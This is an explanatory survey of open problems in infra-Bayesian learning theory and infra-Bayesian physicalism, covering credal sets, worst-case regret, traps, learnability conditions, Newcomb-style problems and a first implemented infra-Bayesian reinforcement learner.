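# Open problems on infra-Bayesian learnability and infra-Bayesian physicalism

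## What is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis?

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents that cannot describe their world exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing it since 2020, as part of Kosoy's research agenda on AI alignment. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a range of hypotheses, each of which gives a definite probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is instead a set of probability distributions, any of which may be the true one, and the agent judges an action by its worst expected result over that set.

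The theory has two main groups of open problems. The first is about learning, specifically which collections of hypotheses allow a single algorithm to do well in the long run, whichever of them is true. The second is about infra-Bayesian physicalism, which extends the theory to agents that are part of the universe they reason about. A physicalist hypothesis describes physics together with the outputs of computer programs, and gives the agent's inputs and outputs no special place.

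### Realizability

A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis it considers, and revises these probabilities as observations come in. If the prior gives the true environment a non-zero probability, learning theorists call the problem realizable and say that the prior has a grain of truth. The agent then has good guarantees, such as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on the merging of opinions, which implies that its predictions converge to the true probabilities, at least for the course of action it actually follows.

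Without a grain of truth, the guarantees no longer hold, which is sometimes harmless and sometimes not. Brittany Gelb, in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives an example with coins. An agent assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and starts out thinking all biases equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it gives the next head a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, this probability converges to 1/2, which is wrong about the mechanism but tolerable as an approximation. But suppose the flips come in blocks that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. At the end of each long block, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just been coming up, and that side then never appears in the next block. The estimate keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, however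 much data the agent sees.

Adding more hypotheses to the prior would not give the agent an exact description of the world, because the agent has to compute with its hypotheses. Each must take less computation than the agent itself, while the world contains the agent and much else. In a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Kosoy also gave a version of the problem that resembles the paradoxes of self-reference: no one can give you a reliable prediction of your own next action, because you might hear it and do the opposite. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, add that an exact description of the physical world as a system of states and transitions would need an astronomically large number of states.

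A reader of Gelb's article found a gap in the argument from limited computing power, because a learner can sometimes identify the true hypothesis without simulating it. Suppose an unknown function labels graphs with numbers, and the only candidates are the size of the largest clique (a set of vertices all joined to each other) and the size of the largest independent set (a set of vertices with no joins between them). Both are NP-hard to compute, so an efficient learner presumably cannot evaluate either in general. But it can tell them apart by asking for the label of the complete graph on $n$ vertices, which is $n$ under the first candidate and 1 under the second. Another commenter accepted the example but thought it mostly immaterial. Rescuing realizability this way would require a class of hypotheses that people can write down without already knowing everything about the universe, that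 an algorithm can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. It is hard to picture such a class, though no theorem rules it out.

Learning theorists have other ways to weaken the assumption. Some add a term to the error bound that grows with the distance between the real environment and the algorithm's hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy point out that this typically requires a hypothesis to be roughly right in every state, and that realistic approximations often fail outside some region. Others let the environment change adversarially between episodes, but even where such learning is tractable, the environment needs a simple, unambiguous description within each episode.

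### Credal sets and worst-case expectation

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe one aspect of the world and leave the rest open. In the 2021 interview, Kosoy gives the example of an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero. The other bits can be anything, including a sequence no computer could produce. The hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions over infinite bit sequences under which every second bit is zero with probability 1.

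Filan asked why the agent shouldn't average over the set and remain Bayesian. Kosoy answered that the average is a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about the other bits too. If the agent can compute those predictions, it has in effect assumed with probability one that the other bits have low computational complexity, an assumption it avoids by keeping the set.

A *credal set* is a non-empty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. Closed means that it contains its limit points, and convex that it contains every mixture of its members. Neither condition restricts the agent's decisions, since a mixture's expected reward always lies between those of its ingredients and so never changes the worst case. For a credal set $\Psi$ and a reward $f$, the worst-case expectation is

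$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f].$$

If a coin's chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7, a bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.4, its expected payoff under the worst distribution in the set. The same bet on tails is worth 0.3, because its worst case is a 70% chance of heads. These values add up to 0.7, even though holding both bets always pays exactly 1. For a Bayesian with a single probability, they would add up to 1. The missing 0.3 is the width of the interval. Because each bet is worth less than 0.5, an infra-Bayesian agent will turn down either one at that price.

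Another of Gelb's examples shows that refusing a bet can be the right choice. There are two independent yes-or-no questions, each with probability 1/2 of a yes. Omega, a powerful predictor, chooses which one to ask. The other player can bet on yes or no, winning \$1.10 if right and losing \$1 if wrong, or can refuse. Bob is a Bayesian who believes that his bet does not affect the answer. Whatever joint distribution he holds over the answers and Omega's choice, he gives yes or no a probability of at least 1/2, so some bet looks profitable and he takes it. But Omega knows the answers and foresees his bets. Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one that he gets wrong. His average payoff is $0.25 \times 1.10 - 0.75 \times 1$, a loss of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, who is infra-Bayesian, holds a credal set containing all the distributions Bob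 might have chosen from. Every way of betting has a negative expected payoff under some member of that set, and refusing is worth zero, so Ingrid refuses. Bob could also avoid the loss, but only by supposing that the answer depends on his bet.

### Policies, environments and regret

Appel and Kosoy consider an agent that acts for $T$ rounds. In each round it takes an action $a$, receives an observation $o$ and collects a reward $r(a,o)$ between 0 and 1. A *policy* $\pi$ maps the history so far to a probability distribution over the next action. An *environment* $\theta$ maps the history and the chosen action to a probability distribution over the next observation. A hypothesis $M$ assigns a credal set $M(a)$ to each action. It is true of $\theta$, written $\theta \models M$, if the environment's distribution lies in $M(a)$ after every history and for every action $a$. A round can also be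 a whole episode of many steps, in which case the action is the policy for that episode and the observation is everything that happens in it.

The environment may follow a different member of the set in each round, and which one it follows may depend on the agent's earlier actions. The early articles on the theory use the name Murphy for whatever picks the worst case.

The *maximin value* of a hypothesis is the best expected reward per round that the agent can guarantee if the hypothesis is true:

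$$V(M) = \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mu}[r(a,o)].$$

*Regret* is the shortfall from that guarantee. Over $T$ rounds it equals $T$ times the maximin value of a true hypothesis, minus the expected reward that the agent obtains, in the worst environment consistent with the hypothesis:

$$\mathrm{REG}(\pi, M, T) = \max_{\theta \models M} \left( T \cdot V(M) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t,o_t)\right] \right).$$

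If an agent can bet on either heads or tails each round with the coin from before, the maximin value is 0.4, so the benchmark over 1,000 rounds is 400. An agent that always bets on heads has zero regret, while one that always bets on tails may collect only 300, for a regret of 100.

Under these definitions, the agent cannot do better by tossing a fair coin of its own to pick a side. That would win half the time if the chance of heads didn't depend on the agent's bet, but the hypothesis constrains the environment separately for each action. Heads may therefore have chance 0.4 when the agent bets on heads and 0.7 when it bets on tails. This is pessimistic, but it fits the approach in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Kosoy and Appel, 2020), which treats a random number generator as one more piece of the environment that may be biased, insecure or missing.

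Work on adversarial learning usually measures regret against what the best fixed action, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. Appel and Kosoy reject this benchmark because of an earlier impossibility theorem about robust Markov decision processes, in which the agent moves between states and each action leads to a credal set over possible next states. For some families of these processes, regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length, whatever the algorithm. Maximin regret avoids this result. The hindsight benchmark also has a conceptual problem, because it assumes that the environment would have made the same moves had the agent acted differently. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that works around people, who may well treat it differently depending on what it did to them last week.

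This makes the regret guarantee weaker. Suppose the coin lands heads 40% of the time. An agent that always bets on heads still has zero regret under the hypothesis "between 0.4 and 0.7", although tails would have won 60% of the rounds. But several hypotheses can be true at once. If the agent's class also contains the true hypothesis "between 0.35 and 0.45", the maximin value of that hypothesis is 0.55, from betting on tails. An algorithm with low regret on every hypothesis in the class must therefore earn close to 0.55 a round here, or more. So an agent that reasons about the worst case can still do well in a friendly environment, and how well it does depends on how narrow the true hypotheses in its class are.

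A class of hypotheses is learnable if some algorithm achieves low regret on every hypothesis in the class. Learnability can fail, for example, when there are traps, which are actions whose bad consequences are permanent.

### Contributions and ultracontributions

Credal sets are enough for the regret bounds above, but they don't hold enough information for the agent to update consistently on what it has seen, as Kosoy and Appel showed with a small example. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, while after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the agent plans ahead without knowing which environment it is in, it should always say "tails", which guarantees an expected reward of 0.5; copying the coin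 guarantees only 0.25. But if it sees heads and then updates each environment separately, both answers look equally good, since each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. This update discards the expected reward from the branch that did not happen, which was 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second if the agent would have said "tails" there. To stay consistent with its earlier plan, the agent has to keep track of that reward and stop rescaling every distribution to a total of one.

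The physicalist papers use an object that allows for this. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, define a *contribution* on a finite set $X$ as a function $\theta : X \to [0,\infty)$ with $\sum_x \theta(x) \le 1$. It is like a probability distribution except that some of the probability may be missing. An *ultracontribution* $\Theta$ is a non-empty, closed, convex set of contributions that is also downward closed: if it contains $\theta$, it contains every contribution that is nowhere larger than $\theta$. If at least one member is a full probability distribution, they call the set an ultradistribution. (The full name is "homogenous ultracontribution", and Gelb's newer articles say "supracontribution" for the same kind of object.)

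The papers on regret bounds use rewards and take minima. The physicalist papers mirror this by using losses and taking maxima, so the expectation of a loss $L$ is $\Theta(L) = \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \theta(L)$. For the coin, let the loss of a bet on heads be 1 if tails comes up and 0 otherwise. The greatest expected loss is 0.6, so the least expected reward is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, as before. Adding all the smaller contributions to a credal set turns it into an ultracontribution, and this doesn't change the maximum as long as losses are never negative. Appel first wrote most of the proofs for the physicalism paper in the reward form, and converting them was fairly straightforward.

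*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, part of Gelb's series, interprets missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$100. On tails, it gives the agent \$10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. With losses rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, gaining \$10,000 has a loss of 0, gaining nothing has a loss of about 0.99, and losing \$100 has a loss of 1. The hypothesis does not specify the prediction, so the worst case is taken over both possibilities.

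If the agent pays and the prediction was "pays", its expected loss is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$. If it pays and the prediction was "refuses", its action on heads contradicts the prediction, so that half of the probability vanishes. This leaves a contribution with total 1/2 and an expected loss of about 0.495. If the agent refuses, the prediction "refuses" gives a loss of about 0.99, and the prediction "pays" gives 0, because the heads half vanishes and the tails half brings \$10,000. Paying is better because its maximum loss over the two predictions is 0.5, compared with about 0.99 for refusing. A contradiction adds no loss, so the prediction tends to be correct in the worst case.

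That does not always happen. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees whether a box is full before choosing whether to take only that box or also a second box that holds \$1,000. The predictor puts \$1 million in the first box only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone after seeing it full. Here the worst case can be a wrong prediction that leaves the first box empty. An agent that would have taken the full box alone then never sees it full, so it cannot contradict the prediction or benefit from its disposition.

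### History and names

Sets of probabilities have long been used in decision theory and mathematical economics under the name of imprecise probability, and Kosoy describes the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism as the connection to reinforcement learning. The founding sequence of articles appeared in August 2020 and replaced Kosoy's scattered earlier posts on "incomplete models". According to the sequence, almost all the ideas and theorems were Kosoy's, while Appel filled out the proofs and wrote the text. The sequence introduced the prefix "infra" for analogues of standard concepts, such as infradistributions for probability distributions and infrakernels for Markov kernels. It now carries a note that its notation is obsolete, with a recommendation to read Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* as an introduction.

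The physicalism paper followed in 2021, and Kosoy gave a technical overview of it in a second interview, Filan's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Both strands are motivated by the problem that an agent that counts itself as part of the universe cannot have a full description of something larger than itself, so it is never in the realizable case. Marcus Ogren's *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2025) revises the definitions, removing a restriction on what a physicalist agent may value.

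Kosoy has since renamed the physicalist theory Formal Computational Realism, though the papers use the older name. On this view, a theory of physics has meaning only in combination with beliefs about what programs output, which a philosopher could fairly call a rejection of physicalism. Kosoy also came to find "infra-Bayesian" a confusing label for a framework that is partly frequentist.

Few of the open problems are labelled conjectures. Appel and Kosoy's paper on regret bounds has one explicit open question, whether a fast algorithm can match a bound that they prove for a slow one. Most of the others are research directions, and *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* ends with a list of them, sorted by how close each is to a mathematical statement. The "more or less formalized" group includes proving that the paper's measure of an agent's intelligence has no upper limit. Regret bounds for physicalist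 agents are in the next group, where the aim is mostly clear but definitions are missing. The last group holds problems that Appel and Kosoy did not necessarily know how to approach, such as whether physicalist agents must agree on which computations the universe runs. Quantum mechanics was also in that group, but there is now a solution, according to a later note in the list.

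## When is a class of infra-Bayesian hypotheses learnable?

Regret over $T$ rounds, as defined above, assumes that the agent has the same guarantee in every round, whatever happened earlier. This assumption can fail in one long interaction without resets, because the agent's actions can change what it can achieve later. A hypothesis therefore has to cover the whole interaction.

### Learnability without resets

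The current definitions come from Gelb's 2025 introduction to credal sets and learnability, and its companion, *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* (2025), proves the results that rest on them. A *destiny* is an infinite sequence of actions and observations. A hypothesis $\Lambda$ (Gelb's term is "crisp causal law") comes from a set of environments. It assigns to each policy $\pi$ the credal set $\Lambda(\pi)$ of distributions over destinies that can arise when the agent follows $\pi$ in one of them. The agent has a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 at each step, and its total loss is the discounted average

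$$L_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \ell_t .$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ close to 1, the agent cares about roughly the next $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so letting $\gamma$ approach 1 is much like letting the horizon grow. Regret is the policy's worst-case expected loss minus the lowest worst-case expected loss that any policy achieves:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\Lambda,\gamma) = \max_{\mu\in\Lambda(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_\mu[L_\gamma] - \min_{\pi'}\max_{\mu\in\Lambda(\pi')}\mathbb{E}_\mu[L_\gamma].$$

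A class $\mathcal{H}$ is learnable if there is a family of policies $\pi_\gamma$, one for each $\gamma$, such that for every hypothesis $\Lambda$ in $\mathcal{H}$, $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_\gamma,\Lambda,\gamma)$ tends to 0 as $\gamma$ tends to 1.

The order of the quantifiers matters because if each hypothesis could have its own family of policies, every class would be learnable by using the optimal policies for each hypothesis. But regret need not vanish equally fast on every hypothesis, so the agent may need a much longer lifetime to learn a complicated one. The policy may also depend on $\gamma$, as if the agent knew in advance roughly how long it had. Gelb calls this version "non-anytime" learnability.

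David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that a countable class is learnable if each of its finite subsets is. The proof lists the hypotheses and, for each $\gamma$, uses a policy that does well on the first $n$ of them, with $n$ growing slowly enough as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Every hypothesis is eventually among the first $n$, so the policy eventually does well on it.

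### Traps

The simplest unlearnable class consists of two environments, which Gelb works through in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025). The first, HeavenHell, comes from a book by Marcus Hutter. An agent that goes left at the first step enters heaven and has a loss of 0 forever, while one that goes right enters hell and has a loss of 1 forever. The second environment swaps the two directions.

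Suppose the agent goes left with probability $p$. Its expected total loss is $1-p$ in HeavenHell and $p$ in the opposite environment. The optimal policy for each environment has a loss of 0, so these are also the agent's regrets. They add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. The regrets don't depend on $\gamma$, so a longer life doesn't reduce them.

The class would be learnable if hell were temporary. If it lasted 100 steps, for example, the agent could go left first and then switch if that turned out badly. Its regret would be at most $1-\gamma^{100}$, which is about 0.63 for $\gamma = 0.99$ but only 0.01 for $\gamma = 0.9999$.

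HeavenHell by itself is learnable, by the policy of going left. A class is not learnable if it contains two such hypotheses that disagree about which action is fatal. Merging them into a single hypothesis that allows both environments gives a learnable class, but with a poor guarantee. The agent's best policy is to go each way with probability 1/2, which has a worst-case expected loss of 1/2. This agent has zero regret but may well end up in hell, so a theorem that a class is learnable is only as useful as the guarantees its hypotheses give.

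Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. According to Kosoy (2019), most of its known regret bounds assume either episodes or the absence of traps. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, the paper in which Kosoy says this, drops both assumptions by letting the agent occasionally hand over a decision to an external advisor. Matolcsi thinks that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what an agent should do when there may be traps, and that infra-Bayesianism doesn't try to provide one.

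### Episodes and Exp3

Resets remove traps because the effects of a mistake end with the episode. Kosoy has pointed out that a standard algorithm, Exp3, is enough to learn a finite class of $N$ episodic hypotheses. Exp3 is for adversarial bandits, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of $N$ arms and sees only that arm's loss, and the losses can change arbitrarily between picks.

For each hypothesis, the agent computes the policy with the lowest worst-case loss over one episode. These $N$ policies are the arms. Exp3 gives each arm a weight, all equal at first. In each episode it picks arm $i$ with a probability $p_i$ proportional to the arm's weight and follows that policy until the episode ends. It then multiplies the weight of arm $i$ by $e^{-\eta \ell/p_i}$, where $\ell$ is the loss for the episode and $\eta$ is a small learning rate. Dividing by $p_i$ compensates for how rarely the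 agent tries some arms.

With a suitable $\eta$, the expected total loss over $K$ episodes exceeds that of any fixed arm by at most $\sqrt{2KN\ln N}$, however the losses arise. Now suppose that hypothesis $j$ is true and guarantees an expected loss of at most $v_j$ per episode to an agent that follows its optimal policy. Arm $j$ then has an expected loss of at most $v_j$ in every episode, whatever happened in earlier ones. So Exp3's expected total is at most $Kv_j + \sqrt{2KN\ln N}$, and its average regret is at most

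$$\sqrt{\frac{2N\ln N}{K}}.$$

For ten hypotheses, the bound on average regret is about 0.07 after 10,000 episodes and 0.007 after a million. The argument doesn't use what the hypotheses have in common, so the bound is too weak to be useful for large classes. For example, twenty yes-or-no parameters give about a million hypotheses, and the bound then falls to 0.1 only after about 3 billion episodes.

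### Is the absence of traps enough?

Without resets, the argument fails at the claim that arm $j$ performs well in every episode. The agent may have previously followed another hypothesis's policy and may have ended up in a state from which policy $j$ cannot recover.

Replying to a researcher who had called the conditions for infra-Bayesian learnability still wide open, Kosoy agreed that they needed work but said it was rather clear that something like "there are no traps" is sufficient. Several results support this. Infra-bandits, in which each action has a fixed credal set of observations, always form a learnable class. Matolcsi's proof uses an agent that plays the action with the lowest average loss so far and explores the others less and less often. Murphy can make a bad action look good for a while, but only by giving the agent low losses.

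Kosoy has also proved learnability for a much broader class, finite-state communicating infra-POMDPs. An infra-POMDP in this class has finitely many hidden states, and each pair of a state and an action determines a credal set over next states. "Communicating" means that for any two states, the agent has a policy that reaches one from the other with probability 1, whatever Murphy does. Kosoy mentions that weaker conditions are enough in a closely related setting. One such condition is that the agent can always force a return to the initial state.

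To turn the general claim into a theorem, one has to define a trap. One workable definition is for an agent with a life of $T$ equally weighted steps. Say that a hypothesis has no traps if there are numbers $v$ and $C$ such that:

- no policy can guarantee an expected total loss below $nv - C$ over the first $n$ steps;
- after any history that the hypothesis allows, some policy guarantees an expected total loss of at most $nv + C$ over the next $n$ steps.

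So past mistakes add at most a fixed amount to the loss. HeavenHell fails the second condition, because $v$ is 0 there but the loss after a wrong turn is $n$. If the agent can see the state, communicating hypotheses satisfy both conditions, with $C$ equal to the longest expected travel time between two states.

The Exp3 argument then works without resets. We cut the agent's life into $K$ blocks of $B$ steps and treat each block as an episode. If hypothesis $j$ is true, arm $j$ has an expected loss of at most $Bv + C$ in each block, so the regret is at most about $KC + B\sqrt{2KN\ln N}$. Longer blocks reduce the first term and increase the second. With $B = T^{1/3}$, both grow as $T^{2/3}$, so average regret shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$. Every finite class without traps in this sense is therefore learnable, and the argument with the list extends this to every countable class without such traps.

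Kosoy found a similar slowdown in classical theory. *Dimensional regret without resets* describes an earlier bound of Kosoy's for deterministic environments, which shrinks as the square root of $1-\gamma$ with episodes but only as the cube root without them. The main result there, a bound for learning without resets or traps, depends on certain measures of the class's complexity instead of the number of states and actions. An infra-Bayesian theorem of this kind would be much more useful than the Exp3 bound, which scales with $\sqrt{N\ln N}$.

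A class without traps can still be too complex to learn. Suppose an agent has to guess a bit at every step, with a loss of 1 for each wrong guess, and the class contains one environment for every possible infinite sequence of right answers. There are no traps, because a wrong guess has no effect on later steps. But any policy is wrong half the time when averaged over all sequences, so its average regret is 1/2 at every discount factor and the class isn't learnable. The environments whose sequences a computer can generate form a countable class, which is learnable.

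A learnable class can contain traps. If going right is fatal under every hypothesis, the agent can go left and learn the rest from there.

### Agents with a prior

A class is learnable if some family of policies learns it, but an infra-Bayesian agent gets its policy from a prior. It minimizes the average, weighted by the prior, of its worst-case loss under each hypothesis. The founding sequence showed that a learnable class can be learned this way. Gelb's version of the result, in the *Proof Section*, is that if a countable class is learnable, it is learned by the policies that are optimal for a non-dogmatic prior, meaning one that gives every hypothesis in the class a positive probability.

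Since the class is learnable, some family of policies has vanishing regret on each hypothesis. The average of these regrets under the prior also vanishes, because finitely many hypotheses have almost all the probability and no regret exceeds 1. The optimal policies do at least as well on this average, so their average regret vanishes too. A hypothesis with prior probability $\zeta$ contributes $\zeta$ times its regret to the average, so its regret is at most $1/\zeta$ times the average, which goes to zero because $\zeta$ is fixed.

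Kosoy suggests a way to assign probabilities to infra-Bayesian hypotheses, though doing so may seem odd because their purpose is to avoid assigning probabilities. The agent starts with a prior over exact descriptions of the world, which would be too hard to compute with. It replaces each description with a cruder hypothesis that is true whenever the description is, and keeps the original probabilities. Even then, finding the optimal policy is usually intractable, so Matolcsi prefers guarantees that hold for any policy with low regret.

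### What low regret leaves out

Matolcsi asked how much such guarantees constrain an agent's behavior in an environment that none of its hypotheses fully describes. In his first example, the agent has a good action and a bad one, and the observations don't depend on which it takes. A classical agent considers only bandits, in which the current action determines the probability of each observation. One policy takes the bad action as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, then switches permanently to the good action once the pattern breaks. Under any bandit the pattern soon breaks, so this policy has very low regret on the whole class. But if the observations always alternate, the policy takes the bad action forever.

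Infra-bandits don't fix this. Suppose the bad action adds a loss of 1 and an observation of 1 adds a loss of 3. If a hypothesis caps the probability of a 1 in each round at some value below 100%, a long run of alternating observations is very unlikely. If the hypothesis allows any sequence of observations, Murphy could alternate them to keep the agent on the bad action, for an average loss of 2.5 per round. But Murphy can cause a loss of 3 per round by always producing 1s, so Murphy has no reason to alternate, and the flawed policy still has low regret.

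Richer hypotheses are better at ruling out flaws in an agent's behavior, even when they don't describe the world exactly. Suppose the observation is 1 exactly when the number of the round is square-free, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it. No finite-state hypothesis generates this sequence, but a simple one captures a large part of it. It requires the observation to be 0 in every round divisible by 4 or 9, and allows anything in the others. Murphy can then produce 1s in two thirds of the rounds, for an average loss of 2. If Murphy produces 1s only in the square-free rounds, about 61% of the total, the average loss falls to 1.82. But if the agent takes the bad action whenever it sees the square-free pattern, its average loss rises to 2.82. Murphy now does better by exploiting the flaw, which gives the agent regret, so an algorithm that learns a class containing this hypothesis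 cannot have the flaw. Matolcsi's main hope for infra-Bayesian learning is that a class small enough for the agent to handle might still approximate every realistic environment well enough to rule out such flaws.

He also considered agents that are optimal for a prior. Suppose that the observations spell out, in Morse code, a promise of a large reward if the agent keeps taking the bad action until some later date. The date passes without a reward, and the observations then spell out another such promise. If the prior is contrived so that the messages are only plausible under hypotheses on which the latest promise is true, the agent can keep complying for a substantial fraction of its life. None of these hypotheses contains a trap, since each promise concerns a limited period. This problem affects both Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents. A prior that favors simple hypotheses might prevent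 it, perhaps for both kinds of agent.

In Matolcsi's best-known example, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, and none of its hypotheses explains such good luck. The regret bound only guarantees that the agent will do about as well as the worst case allows. The agent is now doing much better than that, so it could touch the stove and still meet the bound.

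One proposed remedy is to add hypotheses under which the stove burns and everything else gives an average loss of at most $c$ per step. Matolcsi objected that the average needs a time frame. If the frame has a fixed length, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will refute all such hypotheses. If the frame is the agent's whole life, the hypothesis has to depend on $\gamma$, which breaks learnability. An agent could then consider the hypothesis that the stove will turn things to gold after burning it for half its life, and could test this only by spending half its life being burned.

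He saw no third way, but one candidate is the hypothesis that, for fixed $c$ and $K$, the total loss from everything other than the stove over the first $n$ steps is at most $cn + K$ for every $n$. This bound doesn't depend on $\gamma$, and if the average loss per step from these other sources converges, the hypothesis is true for any $c$ above the limit and a large enough $K$. However, Murphy can keep losses well below the bound for a long time and then impose large ones. The finite-state results therefore don't cover the hypothesis, and it violates the no-trap condition above, so it is unclear whether a useful class of such hypotheses is learnable.

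Matolcsi concluded that the general guarantees we can currently prove are "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones. He thought the next step would be to describe a class detailed enough to give good guarantees but still realistic for an agent smaller than its environment. He was skeptical that we could learn much from theory about what is realistic.

Kosoy replied that an agent that touches the stove is exploring, as any learner must, and that early chemists may have looked just as foolish. Kosoy also thought it natural to assume that some class is both rich and tractable. A version of Solomonoff's simplicity prior for bounded computation almost works, failing only because some problems are computationally hard. The success of deep learning in many domains also suggests a mathematical reason why simple algorithms can do so much.

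Matolcsi answered that his agent had finished exploring the stove, and that it was strange for the weather to cancel what the agent had learned. Kosoy accepted that an agent could touch the stove and still satisfy the regret bound, but expected that natural algorithms would not touch it. An algorithm that picks a plausible hypothesis and follows its optimal policy would touch the stove only if doing so were optimal under some plausible hypothesis.

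Kosoy then looked for a stronger requirement that would rule out the behavior. One proposal was that the agent should converge to a policy that is optimal for the true hypothesis and stays nearly optimal when a little noise is added to the world. Kosoy withdrew it because several hypotheses can be true at once, and there may be no policy that is optimal for all of them. Kosoy tentatively concluded that the agent may have to touch the stove now and then, because under a rich enough prior there is always some way that touching it could be beneficial. This argument explains occasional experiments, but Matolcsi's complaint was about a missing guarantee, and no one has yet found a natural condition that provides it.

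Learnability also restricts the ways to make the agent less pessimistic. Kosoy considered decision rules that sample short stretches of experience from the agent's life and score a policy by a continuous function of the credal set for those stretches. On natural classes such as communicating ones, the worst case is a learnable rule, and so is any fixed mixture of the worst and best cases. Rules under which more ambiguity never lowers the score also seem to be learnable, but they amount to assuming that ambiguity is resolved in the agent's favor. Adding the worst-case values of two different rewards generally gives an unlearnable rule. Whether any other rules are learnable is an open problem. If none are, that would be a new kind of argument for worst-case reasoning.

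### A first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. The agent's beliefs are represented by a finite list of evaluators, each combining a scaled probability distribution with a constant that stores the expected reward from branches that did not happen. The full set of evaluators is infinite, but the program needs only its corners, and updating never creates new corners. At each step, the agent computes the worst-case value of every policy on a list of candidates, picks the best, acts and updates. With a single evaluator, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test bandits.

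In Aryal and colleagues' main test of worst-case regret, one arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per step. Regret is measured against the better arm in the true environment, so the agent's regret is at most 0.3 per step, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. A Bayesian agent whose prior favors the first arm can have a regret of 0.5 per step, when they are 0.3 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage depends on which Bayesian agents it is compared with. Those in the test were certain of one extreme case, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have picked the second arm.

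Another experiment has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has some chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median regret was 9.6, the same as for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. A Bayesian agent whose prior put the share of risky worlds at 1% had a median regret of about 610. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Each pull of the 0.3 arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so 39.6 is equivalent to about a hundred such pulls, and the agent's caution lost it nearly all the benefit of a safe world. The experiment is called a "trap bandit", but the disaster is a single large loss that leaves later choices unchanged,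 unlike hell in HeavenHell.

The agent also played Newcomb's problem. The transparent box held \$1, and the opaque box held \$10 if the predictor expected the agent to leave the transparent box. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking only the opaque box earns $10\alpha$ on average, and taking both earns $10(1-\alpha)+1$. Taking only the opaque box is better when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.55, and the agent switched to it at that point. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

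The program handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and its regret still grows linearly with time. It therefore has no bearing yet on learning without resets, which is hard because actions change the agent's later situation. Aryal and colleagues list multi-step decisions as future work.

### The open question

Let the sets of actions and observations be finite, let losses lie between 0 and 1, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be a countable class of hypotheses. The problem is to find a condition on what the hypotheses in $\mathcal{H}$ allow that holds if and only if there is a family of policies $\pi_\gamma$ with

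$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_\gamma,\Lambda,\gamma)=0 \quad\text{for every } \Lambda\in\mathcal{H}.$$

In a sense, the result about priors already gives such a condition. For any non-dogmatic prior, the class is learnable exactly when the average regret of the optimal policies tends to zero. But checking this requires working out the optimal policies, and the aim is to find a condition that doesn't. For repeated decisions where each round starts afresh, the candidate is a single number, the decision-estimation coefficient.

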